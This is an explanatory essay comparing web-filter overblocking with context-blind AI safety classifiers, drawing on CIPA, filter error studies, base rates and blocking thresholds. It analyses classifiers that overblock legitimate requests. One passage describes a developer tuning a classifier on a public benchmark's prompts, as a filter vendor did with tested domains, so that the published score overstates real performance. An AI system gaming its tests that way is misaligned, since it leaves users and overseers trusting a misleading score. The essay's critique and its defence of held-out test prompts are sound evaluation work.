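# What web-filter overblocking teaches about AI safety classifiers that ignore context

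## Web filters, AI safety classifiers and deployment context

A web filter is software that checks each page a person tries to open and blocks the pages that fall under a rule. Schools and libraries run filters mainly to keep children away from pornography, and internet providers offer them to families. Filters sometimes block pages that the rule was never meant to cover, such as when a pornography filter blocks a page on contraception. This is called overblocking. The opposite error, underblocking, is letting through pages that the rule was meant to block. Researchers have measured both errors for more than twenty years.

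AI companies now use a similar tool, called a safety classifier. This is a model separate from the main AI model that reads requests or answers and decides whether to block them. Like a school web filter, it can overblock because it judges text without information about who is asking or why.

### How a category filter works

Virtually all US school districts buy filters from companies that sort the web into categories, according to The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024), an investigation based on the filtering records of 16 districts. The vendor assigns sites to categories such as "games" or "news", and the customer, which may be a school district, a library or an internet provider, decides which categories to block for which users. When a student enters an address, the filter looks up the site's category and blocks the page if that category is blocked for the student's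 group. Staff can also make exceptions for single sites, which the districts in the investigation routinely had to do.

A web filter shows the same block notice whether the vendor has put a site in the wrong category or the label is accurate but the category is wider than what the school wanted to block. Securly, a filter used in more than 20,000 schools, has a category called "sexual content" that covers sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites and, despite its name, is not designed to include pornography. A school that blocks this category to stop pornography will lose access to sexual health pages even though they are labelled correctly. Securly told The Markup that a separate category helps schools avoid overblocking, because they can choose to allow it for older pupils. That is true for schools that know what the category contains, but many do not, because vendors treat their full lists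 of sites as proprietary.

The customer usually also chooses how strict the filter is. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) reported on a study in which stricter settings blocked far more health pages.

Some filters also match strings of letters, even inside unrelated words. In 2026, the school filter in Richardson, Texas, blocked a student's search for "Trump". The district explained that the software had detected the word "rum", according to WBAP's *SBOE Member* (2026). The software found those letters but didn't check whether they had anything to do with alcohol. Engineers call this the Scunthorpe problem, after an English town whose name contains an obscenity.

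A category filter can apply different rules to different groups of users. The Rockwood district, near St. Louis, unblocked the website of The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ+ young people, for its high schoolers but kept it blocked for younger pupils. The filter takes little else about the user into account, so a pupil writing an essay on suicide prevention gets the same page or block notice as a pupil in the same group who is in distress.

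### What US law requires, and what schools block

The Children's Internet Protection Act, which Congress passed in December 2000, requires schools and libraries that want E-Rate discounts to certify that they run a "technology protection measure", in practice a filter, on their computers. E-Rate is a federal programme that discounts internet services by 20 to 90 percent. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, administers the rule and restates it in *Ensuring Children’s Safe Use of Screens and E-Rate-Funded Services* (2026).

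The filter has to protect every user against obscene images and child pornography, and users under 17 against images that are "harmful to minors". The Children's Internet Protection Act defines that last phrase narrowly. A picture meets the definition only if, judged with respect to minors, it appeals to a prurient interest in nudity, sex or excretion, depicts sexual acts or genitals in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

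This duty covers only images. It doesn't apply to written pages about contraception, drug overdose or abortion, and it normally wouldn't apply to an anatomical diagram either, because the diagram has scientific value.

The second duty is looser. According to the FCC's public guide, *Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA)*, each school or library must also adopt an internet safety policy on minors' access to "inappropriate matter", after public notice and at least one hearing. Local bodies decide what counts as inappropriate. Under Section 1702, nothing in the Act stops a school or library from blocking more than the law covers, although staff may disable the filter for an adult with a lawful purpose.

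Districts therefore have an incentive to overblock, because they can lose their subsidy for failing to filter pornography but face no penalty under the Act for filtering too much. Officials in Rockwood and in Manatee County, Florida, described much the same working rule to The Markup, which was to block any category with no clear educational purpose.

Districts go well beyond the legal minimum, though by very different amounts. They filter text as well as pictures. In the 13 districts that disclosed the categories behind their blocks, the most frequently blocked were games, social media, advertising, entertainment, audio and video, and search engines. Pornography and nudity were not in any district's top ten. This ranking is an imperfect guide to what districts choose to filter, because it counts blocked attempts. A single page can trigger several blocks when it tries to load advertisements,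 and few students may look for pornography at school. The list of blocked categories is better evidence. Most of the districts blocked social media, which the FCC said in 2011 the Act does not require, and a handful blocked sex education sites. Teachers report blocks on sex education more often than these records would suggest. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reported that about half the teachers in a national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said their schools block information on sexual orientation and reproductive health.

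The rule may change. In June 2026 the FCC asked for comments on whether filtering should extend to every device on a school's network, including students' own phones, and on whether to revisit its 2011 position on social media. Meltzer (2026) reports in *Trump’s support for AI in schools could be undercut* that the commission was also considering whether to end E-Rate or tie it to limits on screen time. Ending the subsidy would remove the government's main means of requiring schools to filter, but schools could still keep their filters.

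### The British agreement

The United Kingdom introduced home web filters by agreement with broadband providers. A 2011 review of the "commercialisation and sexualisation of childhood" recommended that companies offer parental controls voluntarily, with regulation to follow if they did not. In July 2013 the government announced that the four largest providers, BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media, had agreed to offer new customers a family filter by the end of that year, as SCL's *Ofcom Report on Internet Safety Measures* recounts. Open Rights Group's *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms* stresses that the agreement followed private meetings with ministers and MPs, and that no law has ever obliged providers to filter. The Digital Economy Act 2017 permits filtering if the customer's terms of service provide for it.

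The agreement relied on defaults. New customers faced an "unavoidable choice" during set-up, with the filter already selected, so clicking "next" would switch it on, as the government explained in *Parents unaware of internet filters says report*. Early uptake was still low, at 4 percent of new customers at Virgin Media, 5 percent at BT, 8 percent at Sky and 36 percent at TalkTalk, which had sold a similar service since 2011. Sky later began switching the filter on for existing customers who had never made a choice. Open Rights Group put Sky's uptake after that change at 30 to 40 percent, compared with about 6 percent at BT.

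Politicians had promoted the filters as protection from pornography, but the blocked categories were much broader. Silicon UK's *Ofcom Reports On Successful Implementation Of ‘Porn Filters’* lists suicide and self-harm, drugs, crime, violence and file sharing under the same "adult content" label. The providers bought their filters from outside suppliers such as Symantec, and Open Rights Group found no consistent or public criteria for what was blocked. One provider would block a site that another allowed. BT answered complaints with an automatic reply saying that its supplier ran the process and that BT was not involved.

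A home filter of this kind also has less information about its users than a school filter. It covers every device on the household's connection, only the account holder can change it, and only one age level can be active at a time. A six-year-old, a sixteen-year-old, their parents and a lodger who does not know the filter exists all get the same setting.

### What a safety classifier does

A safety classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers, the answer before the user receives it, or both, depending on how the developer sets it up. It outputs a label or a score, which ordinary software then acts on.

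Microsoft supplies a content filter with the models on its Azure cloud service. It runs both the request and the answer through classification models that cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. For each category, the classifier rates the text's severity as safe, low, medium or high. Text rated "safe" always passes. For certain models, the business that builds the product can adjust the filter, with separate settings for requests and answers. Much as with a web filter, the vendor draws up the categories and the customer chooses how much to block. But the classifier has to label every new message as it comes in, whereas a web filter's vendor labels a site before the student visits it.

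Users often confuse a classifier's block with a refusal by the main model because the two can look the same. Developers train the main model to decline some requests, and it writes the refusal itself after processing the whole conversation, including any instructions from the business that runs the product. If the business states in those instructions that its users are hospital nurses, the model may reply differently. A classifier may receive the same instructions or only the latest message, depending on the developer. It can also block an answer that the main model would have given, and if a business loosens its classifier, the main model will still refuse the requests it was trained to decline.

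When a classifier flags a message, the product may block it and show the user an error or a stock apology. It may instead use a fallback, sending the request to a less capable model rather than refusing it. It can also show a warning, such as a crisis line number, and let the conversation continue. Unlike a blocked user, someone whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, possibly a worse one, and may never learn that a classifier stepped in.

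### One question in three deployments

Suppose that someone types: "What is the lethal dose of paracetamol?"

In a public chatbot, a question about medicine overdoses could come from almost anyone, including a parent whose toddler has got into the medicine cupboard, a novelist working on a plot, or someone thinking of killing themselves. In a school tutor, the person asking is probably a teenager, perhaps doing homework on how the liver handles drugs, and the school has a duty of care whatever the reason for the question. In a hospital tool that requires a staff login, the person is most likely a nurse or pharmacist with an overdose patient to treat, and a refusal wastes time that the patient may need.

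The deployment context of a filter or an AI model is the product, users, task and institution around it. The three cases here use the same words in different contexts. A classifier is context-blind if it gives a text the same verdict in every deployment context. If such a classifier blocks the paracetamol question, it overblocks in the hospital, and if it allows the question, it may underblock in the chatbot or the school. People can reasonably disagree about the right reply in those two settings, though, since a plain refusal may be a poor way to treat someone in crisis and certainly fails the parent.

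The written categories do not settle how to classify the seven-word question about a painkiller. In Microsoft's scheme for self-harm, the "safe" level includes medical and educational text and first-aid tips, and the "high" level includes research into methods that lead to death. The question could fit either description, depending on why the person is asking, and a classifier cannot tell that from the question alone. The person could add "I'm a nurse", but anyone can type that. A hospital login is much harder to fake, but the classifier receives it only if the product is built to pass it on.

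Schools, libraries and internet providers have tried three remedies for overblocking, and each has a counterpart for AI. Whitelisting exempts named sites or verified users from a filter that otherwise stays in force. A per-context policy is a rule or threshold written for one deployment and applied only there, so the hospital tool and the school tutor would each have their own. Wholesale disabling turns the filter off entirely for a user or a deployment.

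Web filters and AI safety classifiers that cannot see context are similar enough to be worth comparing, but they differ in two ways. A classifier processes whole sentences, so it can pick up clues that a category filter misses by relying on a list of web addresses. But its mistakes are harder to confirm. A researcher who suspects a web filter of overblocking can open the page and check. The paracetamol question has no page to open, and whether blocking it was a mistake depends on a person whom the researcher usually cannot identify.

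## How blocking errors are counted, and why the setting changes the answer

Suppose a researcher has a set of web pages or requests and knows which ones the rule was meant to block. Running a filter over the set gives four counts: legitimate items blocked, legitimate items allowed, prohibited items blocked, and prohibited items allowed. Researchers combine these counts in several ways, and they call more than one of the results the "error rate".

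$$\text{Overblock rate} = \frac{\text{legitimate items blocked}}{\text{all legitimate items}}$$

$$\text{Catch rate} = \frac{\text{prohibited items blocked}}{\text{all prohibited items}}$$

$$\text{Wrong share of blocks} = \frac{\text{legitimate items blocked}}{\text{all items blocked}}$$

The overblock rate is the chance that a legitimate request will be blocked. The wrong share of blocks is the chance that a given block is a mistake. These numbers can be very different for the same filter.

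People who test spam filters usually report the catch rate and the overblock rate together, because a filter can reach a 100 percent catch rate by blocking everything, or a zero overblock rate by blocking nothing. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) gives a sample entry from a league table of spam filters, in which a product catches 99.56 percent of spam and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate mail.

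Which spam filter is better depends on how much of the mail is spam and how bad each kind of mistake is. A single score based only on the catch rate and the overblock rate accounts for neither. Microsoft's *A Common Set of Metrics, part 4* (2008) divides the first rate by the second. Filter A, which catches 91 percent of spam and blocks 5 percent of legitimate mail, scores 18.2. Filter B, at 71 percent and 2 percent, scores 35.5, almost twice as high. But in a mailbox with 100 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones, Filter A makes 14 mistakes and Filter B makes 31. If the same 100 spam messages arrive among 9,900 legitimate ones, Filter A makes 504 mistakes and Filter B makes 227.

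### Peacefire's test of 1,000 domains

In 2000 several filter companies claimed that their staff reviewed every site before blocking it. Bennett Haselton, who ran Peacefire, a website critical of filtering software, tested that claim in *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs* (2000). He ran the first 1,000 active .com domains from an official list, as of June 14, 2000, through popular filters. He then looked at each site blocked as pornography and judged whether it was pornographic.

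The sample was the first 1,000 names on an alphabetical list, so it was not random. Haselton (2002), in *A Critique of Filtering*, explained that he openly opposed filtering and expected companies to accuse him of picking sites he already knew were wrongly blocked. Using the first 1,000 names ruled out that accusation. He also repeated the analysis on 1,000 random .com sites and got error rates within about 10 percent of the originals.

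The last column below is a calculation from his counts, and assumes that about 980 of each 1,000 sites were legitimate.

| Filter | Sites blocked | Blocked wrongly | Wrong share of blocks | Overblock rate (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurfWatch | 51 | 42 | 82% | 4.3% |
| Cyber Patrol | 21 | 17 | 81% | 1.7% |
| SafeServer | 29 | 10 | 34% | 1.0% |
| Bess (second 1,000 domains) | 26 | 7 | 27% | 0.7% |
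| AOL Parental Controls ("mature teen") | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0.1% |

Haselton reported an "error rate" of 82 percent for SurfWatch, meaning that 82 percent of the sites it blocked were blocked wrongly. SurfWatch blocked about 4 percent of innocent sites, but a reader could easily take the "error rate" to mean that it blocked 82 percent of them.

It was the right number for his purpose. He argued that if people had reviewed each site, fewer than 1 percent of the blocked sites would have been mistakes, from causes such as clerical errors. The wrongly blocked sites were about plumbing, aluminium siding and home repair, and he said he found no borderline cases. A small overblock rate can still affect many sites. At Cyber Patrol's rate of 17 errors per 1,000, several hundred thousand of the 22 million .com domains that existed by 2002 would be wrongly blocked.

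Haselton did not measure the catch rate, but his counts set an upper limit on it. SafeServer correctly blocked 19 pornographic sites among the first 1,000 domains, so there were at least 19. SurfWatch correctly blocked nine, or less than half. Cyber Patrol and AOL caught four each, or about a fifth at most. (This assumes that the sites didn't change between the SurfWatch test in August and the others in the following months.) AOL had the lowest share of wrong blocks partly because it blocked so few sites.

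The samples were small. Haselton warned that AOL's five blocked sites were too few to support any percentage, and that a measured error rate of 50 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. Even that range is enough to reject a vendor's claim of 99 percent accuracy. Susan Getgood, speaking for Cyber Patrol, attributed its errors to an old bug that could block a hardware shop because the shop shared a server with a pornographic site. She said the company had fixed the bug in the versions that schools and libraries used. If she was right, the errors are weaker evidence of whether staff reviewed the list, but the shops were still blocked.

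### The retest of Bess

Peacefire published the SurfWatch results in August 2000, before it had tested the other filters, so any company could look up the 1,000 domains and correct its filter's mistakes on them.

Haselton ran Bess, a filter made by N2H2, on somewhat more than 1,000 domains in September and again in October. By October, N2H2 had corrected every error up to the 965th domain, but the next error, at the 1,196th, and all those after it remained. Haselton concluded that N2H2 had gone through the first 1,000 domains and stopped. Bess now made no errors on those 1,000. He used the second 1,000 instead, and 7 of Bess's 26 blocks there were wrong.

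David Forsyth, who took part in the workshop where Haselton presented this work, suggested that the large difference between the two samples showed that 1,000 sites were too few. Sampling noise is a fair worry in general, but it can't explain why sites that Bess had blocked in September were open in October, or why the corrections stopped so close to the 1,000th domain. Haselton was unsure whether to call the corrections cheating, since N2H2 had only fixed errors.

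Those fixes helped people who wanted to visit the sites, but they made the first 1,000 domains useless for estimating how Bess would treat the other 22 million. The same can happen with an AI safety classifier if its developer trains it on the prompts from a published benchmark. The classifier will allow those prompts but may still block similar unpublished ones. Testers can guard against this by keeping some prompts private or by drawing new ones from the same source, as Haselton did. If the classifier does much better on the public prompts than on the new ones, the public score probably overstates how well it works. Publication doesn't always spoil a test, since Haselton found no sign that the makers of the other filters had corrected anything.

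### Which items go into the test

*Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* (Resnick, Hansen and Richardson, 2004) treats some overblocking and underblocking as inevitable, which makes it important to measure both properly. Paul Resnick, a professor of information at the University of Michigan, told a court in the *Declaration of Paul Resnick* that the paper described what he had learned about testing methods from an earlier study of health websites. Richardson, Resnick and colleagues built the test set for that study, *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (2002), by simulating teenagers' searches.

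The court case was about a library district in Washington State that refused to turn off its filter for adults. Haselton tested the filter on behalf of the patrons who sued, this time on a random sample of domains. Resnick, whom the library hired to assess Haselton's study, objected that people in a library do not visit random domains. Neither google.com nor yahoo.com was in the sample, though patrons would almost certainly use both. He also expected the filter to make fewer errors on popular sites, because the vendor would put more work into classifying them. He reported that his own study confirmed this.

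Haselton had already accepted much of this in 2002, when he said that filters make fewer errors on popular sites because somebody has usually spotted and corrected them, but that people also spend time on less popular sites. The two men were measuring different things. A random sample of domains is a good test of how carefully a vendor compiled its list, but a library that wants to know how often its patrons run into a wrong block should test the pages they visit.

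The difference can be large. Library users and others challenged the Children's Internet Protection Act in court in 2002. According to the plaintiffs' proposed findings, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the government's expert, Cory Finnell, found that 7 to 15 percent of the sites blocked in public libraries were blocked wrongly. Haselton's 82 percent for SurfWatch is also the share of blocks that were wrong. But Finnell examined blocks in libraries, Haselton examined blocks on an alphabetical list, and they tested different products, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

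Resnick also objected that Haselton had classified the sites alone, using loose criteria. Resnick's own team used stricter methods and still disagreed about how to classify some pages. This objection matters less for the 2000 test, where the wrongly blocked sites belonged to plumbers and hardware shops, than it would for a test full of sexual health pages. It is likely to matter a great deal for AI classifiers, because reasonable people disagree about many of the requests they block.

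One study can also produce two very different but compatible findings. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, tested school filters and calculated an "overblocking rate" by checking a sample of blocked pages, so despite its name, the rate measures the share of blocks that were wrong. EFF found that 97 to 99 percent of the blocked pages fell outside the criteria in the Children's Internet Protection Act. Yet the filters blocked only 0.5 to 5 percent of search results on school curriculum topics at their least restrictive settings, and up to about 70 percent at their most restrictive. The first finding suggests that the law required almost none of the blocks. The second suggests that a pupil doing research at a school with loose settings could still reach most pages.

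### Base rates

The wrong share of blocks depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are prohibited. If $b$ is the base rate, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the overblock rate, then:

$$\text{wrong share of blocks} = \frac{f(1-b)}{f(1-b) + cb}$$

Suppose a classifier with a 90 percent catch rate and a 5 percent overblock rate receives 10,000 requests in each of three deployments.

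| Base rate | Prohibited requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Wrong share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 900 | 450 | 33% |
| 1 in 100 | 90 | 495 | 85% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | about 500 | 98% |

The classifier separates the two kinds of request equally well in every row, but its blocks go from mostly right in the first deployment to almost all wrong in the last, because so few requests there should be blocked. To bring the share of wrong blocks back down to 33 percent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, with the same catch rate, the developer would have to cut the overblock rate from 5 percent to about 0.045 percent.

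Philip Stark, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, saw this effect in real filters. The US Department of Justice commissioned his study to defend the Child Online Protection Act, a 1998 law on commercial material harmful to minors. In *The Effectiveness of Internet Content Filters*, Stark (2011) apologised that his data, from 2005 and 2006, were already stale. But they are unusually useful here because he tested the same filters on several populations of pages.

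Adult pages made up 1.1 percent of the Google and MSN search indexes, 1.7 percent of the results of ordinary searches, and 14.1 percent of the results of the most popular searches. According to Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, the most restrictive filter would block 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page it blocked in the indexes, about 7.6 in ordinary search results, and about 1.1 in the results of the most popular searches. The share of blocked pages that were clean therefore fell from about 96 percent in the indexes to 88 percent in ordinary results and 52 percent in the most popular ones.

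Stark's figures also show that a filter's overblock rate varies with the pages it is tested on, although the worked example treats the rate as fixed. SafeEyes, a home filter, blocked about 3 percent of clean pages in the indexes, 2 percent in ordinary search results and 16.5 percent in the results of the most popular searches. Most of the other filters also did worse on the popular searches than on the indexes. This seems to conflict with Resnick's finding that filters make fewer errors on popular sites, though a popular search can lead to an obscure site. More than a third of these popular searches returned at least one adult page, so perhaps the filters blocked clean pages in the results because they resembled the adult ones.

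Even so, Stark's test was easy on the filters, because he measured overblocking only on pages with no nudity and no reference to sex. He put pages that showed genitals in an educational context, for example, in a separate category and did not count them. His overblock rates are therefore weak evidence of how the same filters would treat a page on contraception.

### When a block is worth its cost

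A high share of wrong blocks doesn't prove that a classifier should stop blocking. Five hundred needless refusals might be acceptable if the classifier also stopped nine people from doing something terrible, but not if it only stopped nine rude jokes.

Decision theory gives a simple rule for this. Let $p$ be the probability that a request will lead to harm, given its text and its deployment context. Let $C_{fp}$ be the cost of a wrong block (a false positive) and $C_{fn}$ the cost of a miss (a false negative). Blocking does damage only if the request was legitimate, so its expected cost is $(1-p)C_{fp}$. Allowing the request has an expected cost of $pC_{fn}$. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

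$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

If a miss and a wrong block are equally bad, the classifier should block only requests that have more than a 50 percent chance of being harmful. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrong block, that threshold falls to 5 percent. Microsoft mentioned that some users of spam filters consider a wrong block twice as bad as a miss, which would put their threshold at 67 percent.

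The rule also applies to the classifier in the table if "prohibited" means harmful and a miss is again 19 times as bad as a wrong block. At a base rate of 1 in 10, a flagged request has a 67 percent chance of being harmful, far above the 5 percent threshold, so the product should block it. The chance falls to just under 2 percent at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, so the product should let the request through. Blocking at that lower base rate would make sense only if a miss were more than about 55 times as bad as a wrong block.

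The harm from errors is harder to estimate than their probability, and it depends partly on what happens after a block. Resnick, Hansen and Richardson note that easy appeals and quick overrides make errors less harmful. By the rule above, an organisation that offers them can reasonably block more, but the overrides must be quick in practice. In their *Plaintiffs' Counterstatement of Facts in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the patrons who sued the Washington library counted 90 automated requests to unblock sites between October 2007 and February 2008. They said the library took more than a day to answer 25 of them and answered only eight within an hour. Someone who came to the library to do an assignment may well have gone home before getting an answer. An AI product can also reduce the harm from a wrong block by falling back to a weaker model, if that model's answer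 is good enough to use.

### What a context-blind classifier has to do

The rule asks for the probability of harm given both the text and the context. A context-blind classifier has only the text. The best it can do is to average over all the deployments that the text might have come from:

$$p_{\text{average}} = w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_np_n$$

Here $p_1$ is the probability of harm when this text arrives in the first deployment, $w_1$ is the share of all copies of the text that arrive there, and so on for the other deployments.

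Suppose the question about a lethal dose of paracetamol comes only from a hospital tool and a public chatbot. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it leads to harm 0.2 percent of the time in the hospital tool and 6 percent of the time in the chatbot, and that the threshold for blocking is 5 percent in both. A classifier that knew the context would allow the question in the hospital tool and block it in the chatbot.

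If each place sends half of the questions, the average is 3.1 percent. The context-blind classifier allows the question everywhere, which is too lax for the chatbot. If the chatbot grows until it sends 90 percent of the questions, the average rises to 5.4 percent, and the classifier blocks the question everywhere once its developer updates it. Hospital staff then lose access to an answer because the chatbot's usage grew.

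In practice the gap is probably wider, because the harm from errors differs too. A wrong block in a hospital can delay treatment, so the threshold there should be above 5 percent. A real classifier's weights come from the mix of requests its developer used to train and tune it. If most of those came from a public chatbot, the classifier will handle a nurse's requests much as it handles the public's.

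A classifier that ignores context is bound to make errors in some deployments only when the right decision about the same words differs between deployments, as it does for many questions about drugs, overdoses and sex. Improving its understanding of language won't remove that error, because the words are the same. For many other requests, the classifier can safely ignore context because the right decision is the same everywhere. For example, it should allow a request for a bread recipe and block a request for sexual images of children in every deployment.

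## Controlled tests of web filters on health information

The most careful test of how web filters treat health pages is still the one Richardson, Resnick and colleagues published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) in December 2002. Schwartz (2002) pointed out in *Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds* that most earlier tests came from organisations with a strong view for or against filters. The Kaiser Family Foundation, a health charity, paid $200,000 for the 2002 test. According to Government Technology's *Net Filters Can Block Health Sites*, Kaiser had its own interest in the results because it publishes sexual health information and wanted to know how much of it students and library users could not reach.

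### How the JAMA test worked

The researchers based their simulated searches on 69 searches for health information that they watched 12 teenagers carry out. They then ran 24 health terms and 6 pornographic terms through each of six search engines. The searches returned 3,987 different web addresses. According to a summary of the study by EmpowHER, a women's health site, 2,467 had health information, 516 had pornography and 1,004 had neither. The researchers counted pages with both as pornography. They also tested 586 leading health sites recommended for teenagers, which brought the number of health sites to 3,053.

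Accounts of the study differ on whether it covered six filters or seven. The team tested six products that schools and libraries commonly used and one that families used at home. Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (2002) lists the six as CyberPatrol, 8e6, SmartFilter, Websense, Symantec and N2H2.

Each filter ran at three settings. The loosest blocked only pornography. The intermediate setting, which the team modelled on one statewide school network, added nudity, weapons, hate material and illicit drugs. The strictest blocked every category that a school or library could want to block, including tobacco, dating and swimsuits. It allowed only news, health, education, finance, search engines and job searches.

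| Setting | Health sites blocked | Recommended teen health sites blocked | Pornographic sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 1.4% | 0.5% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 2.5% | 90% |
| Strictest | 24% | 23% | 91% |

The first two columns of results are overblock rates and the last is the catch rate, all averaged across products.

### What each step up in strictness cost

Suppose that pupils try to open 1,000 health sites and 1,000 pornographic ones. Moving from the loosest setting to the intermediate one blocks 30 more pornographic sites and 36 more health sites, which is close to one for one. Moving from there to the strictest setting blocks only 10 more pornographic sites and 190 more health sites. The second step would be worth taking only if missing a pornographic site were about 19 times as bad as losing a health site, or worse still if pupils open more health sites than pornographic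 ones. (The 19 is rough, because a gap of one point between rounded percentages could really be anything from almost nothing to two points.)

CBS News' *Internet Filters Can Work* argued for loose settings by saying that they let through only 4 percent more pornography. That is a difference of four percentage points, from 9 percent of pornographic sites at the strictest setting to 13 percent at the loosest, so the strictest setting stopped almost a third of what the loosest one missed. Someone who cares only about pornography has a reason to prefer the strictest setting. But 9 percent is still plenty for a teenager who is looking for pornography on purpose and can try another site when one is blocked.

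The filters caught 62 percent of the pornographic sites that turned up in health searches, where a teenager might find them by accident, compared with 89 percent of those that turned up in searches for pornography. The lower rate is a concern because protecting children from accidental exposure is one of the main reasons for having a filter. It probably matters less than it sounds, though, since according to The Communication Initiative's *Digital Pulse*, the researchers also concluded that health searches did not often lead to pornography.

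At the loosest setting, the filters blocked the recommended teen sites about a third as often as health sites in general, and at the intermediate setting about half as often. At the strictest setting, the difference disappeared. A plausible explanation is that vendors had checked the well-known sites and corrected their labels. That would prevent mistakes, but a filter will still block a correctly labeled page on contraception if the school has blocked its category. If so, much of the 24 percent was blocked because of the categories the researchers switched on, and a more accurate filter with the same categories would have blocked many of the same pages.

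The choice of product mattered less than the setting for how many health sites a pupil lost, but it had a large effect on which ones. At the loosest setting, the average product blocked 1.4 percent of the health sites, while 5 percent were blocked by at least one product. Each blocked site was therefore blocked by fewer than two products on average, so two schools with different products could have lost almost entirely different sites. At the strictest setting, 63 percent of the health sites were blocked by at least one product.

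### Sexual health and drugs

At the loosest setting, the filters blocked few health sites on average, but the rate was much higher for a few search terms. They blocked about 10 percent of the health sites found with "safe sex", "condoms" and "gay". At the intermediate setting, they blocked 20 percent of those found with "safe sex" and 27 percent of those found with "condoms".

CBS News reported that, at the strictest setting, the filters blocked 55 percent of the sites on condoms, 50 percent on safe sex, 35 percent on birth control, 32 percent on pregnancy, 23 percent on sexually transmitted diseases and 6.9 percent on breast cancer. David Burt, a spokesman for N2H2, acknowledged to Women's eNews that filters used to block breast cancer pages by accident. He said they no longer did, which was nearly true at loose settings.

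Several news reports gave the 50 percent figure as the rate for sexual health as a whole. The rates for pregnancy and sexually transmitted diseases are too low for the overall rate to be that high, and Schwartz reported the figure as the rate for safe sex.

The filters blocked far more of the sites found by searching for "condoms" than of those found by searching for "birth control", though the subjects are closely related. They may have reacted to words that pornographic pages also use. But the two searches also return different kinds of site. A search for condoms finds shops, and the filters blocked a site selling Trojan condoms. A filter vendor could reasonably have put that site in a different category from a medical leaflet.

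Many of the blocked pages were unobjectionable. At the strictest setting, some filters blocked a page on genital herpes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a birth control guide from the Food and Drug Administration. Government Technology reported that Symantec's filter blocked a herpes fact sheet from the National Institutes of Health even at its loosest setting. The strictest filters also blocked JAMA's own women's health site.

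The intermediate setting added illicit drugs to the blocked categories, and the strictest setting added tobacco. Vicky Rideout, a vice president at Kaiser, warned that an attempt to block sites that encourage drug use can also block sites that try to prevent it. A survey of filter studies by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, includes cases of this from other tests. In 1997 Peacefire set SmartFilter to block drugs and four other categories, and the filter blocked the National Institute on Drug Abuse, a US government research agency. When *Consumer Reports* tested Norton's family filter in 2001, it blocked the same agency. These examples show that the error happened with two products, but not how often.

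### Filter tests in the library case

Both sides in the 2002 challenge to the Children's Internet Protection Act presented filter tests at trial. In its opinion that May, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania examined the tests at length and found methodological flaws in every attempt to measure error rates.

Two experts tested lists they had compiled themselves. Chris Lemmons of eTesting Laboratories, for the government, searched Google for pornographic phrases and collected 197 sites that filters should block. He built a second list of innocent sites that filters might block by mistake, using terms such as "breast feeding", "safe sex" and "anal cancer". Chris Hunter, a graduate student who testified for the challengers, had compiled a list of 200 sites, half from web searches and half from groups and topics he chose. The Brennan Center gives his 1999 results for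 SurfWatch, which blocked 16 of the 36 sites he considered objectionable (a catch rate of 44 percent) and 12 of the other 164 (an overblock rate of 7 percent).

The judges gave both lists little weight because the sites were neither randomly sampled nor representative of what library users visit. The same objection applies less strongly to the JAMA test because its searches imitated those of real teenagers.

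The judges paid more attention to two studies of real blocks in public libraries. Finnell, the government's expert, reviewed the blocked sites in three library systems. David Biek, the head librarian at Tacoma's main library, reviewed a random sample of his own library's blocks.

| Library and filter | Reviewer | Period | Blocks reviewed | Wrong share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | Finnell | August 2001 | 836 | 6.3% |
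| Westerville, Websense | Finnell | 1–3 October 2001 | 185 | 14.6% |
| Greenville, N2H2 | Finnell | 2–15 August 2001 | 1,674 | 5.4% |
| Tacoma, Cyber Patrol | Biek | October 2000 | 786 | 2% |

Both men judged these blocks against the vendors' own category definitions. When Biek used his library's policy instead, his figure doubled to 4 percent. The share of blocks counted as wrong would have been even higher under the Act's narrower definitions. One of the pages N2H2 blocked in Greenville was about ectopic pregnancy, according to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs’ Joint Proposed Findings of Fact*.

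The court treated Finnell's percentages as minimums. Its best reason was that library users knew about the filter and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell also kept no copies of the pages, so nobody could check his judgements. The third reason, that he counted each blocked site once however many people tried to open it, is weaker. Counting this way reduced Tacoma's 2,812 blocked requests to 895 sites, which understates the number of requests wrongly blocked. But it also removes repeated attempts to open the same pornographic site, so it could have raised or lowered the percentage of blocks that were wrong.

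### Edelman's half a million pages

Benjamin Edelman, a Harvard student who testified for the challengers, tried to find as many wrong blocks as he could. He took pages from parts of the Yahoo directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government", and added similar pages that Google suggested. Between February and October 2001 he ran more than 500,000 addresses through Cyber Patrol, N2H2, SmartFilter and Websense, with only their sexual categories switched on. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked.

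Joseph Janes, who taught information science at the University of Washington, had reviewers check a random sample of 699 of these pages. The reviewers thought 474, or 68 percent, would be useful in a library and 165 would not. They could not find the other 60. Whether a page is useful in a library is a looser test than whether a filter was wrong to block it, but the judges accepted that at least a few thousand of Edelman's pages were wrongly blocked.

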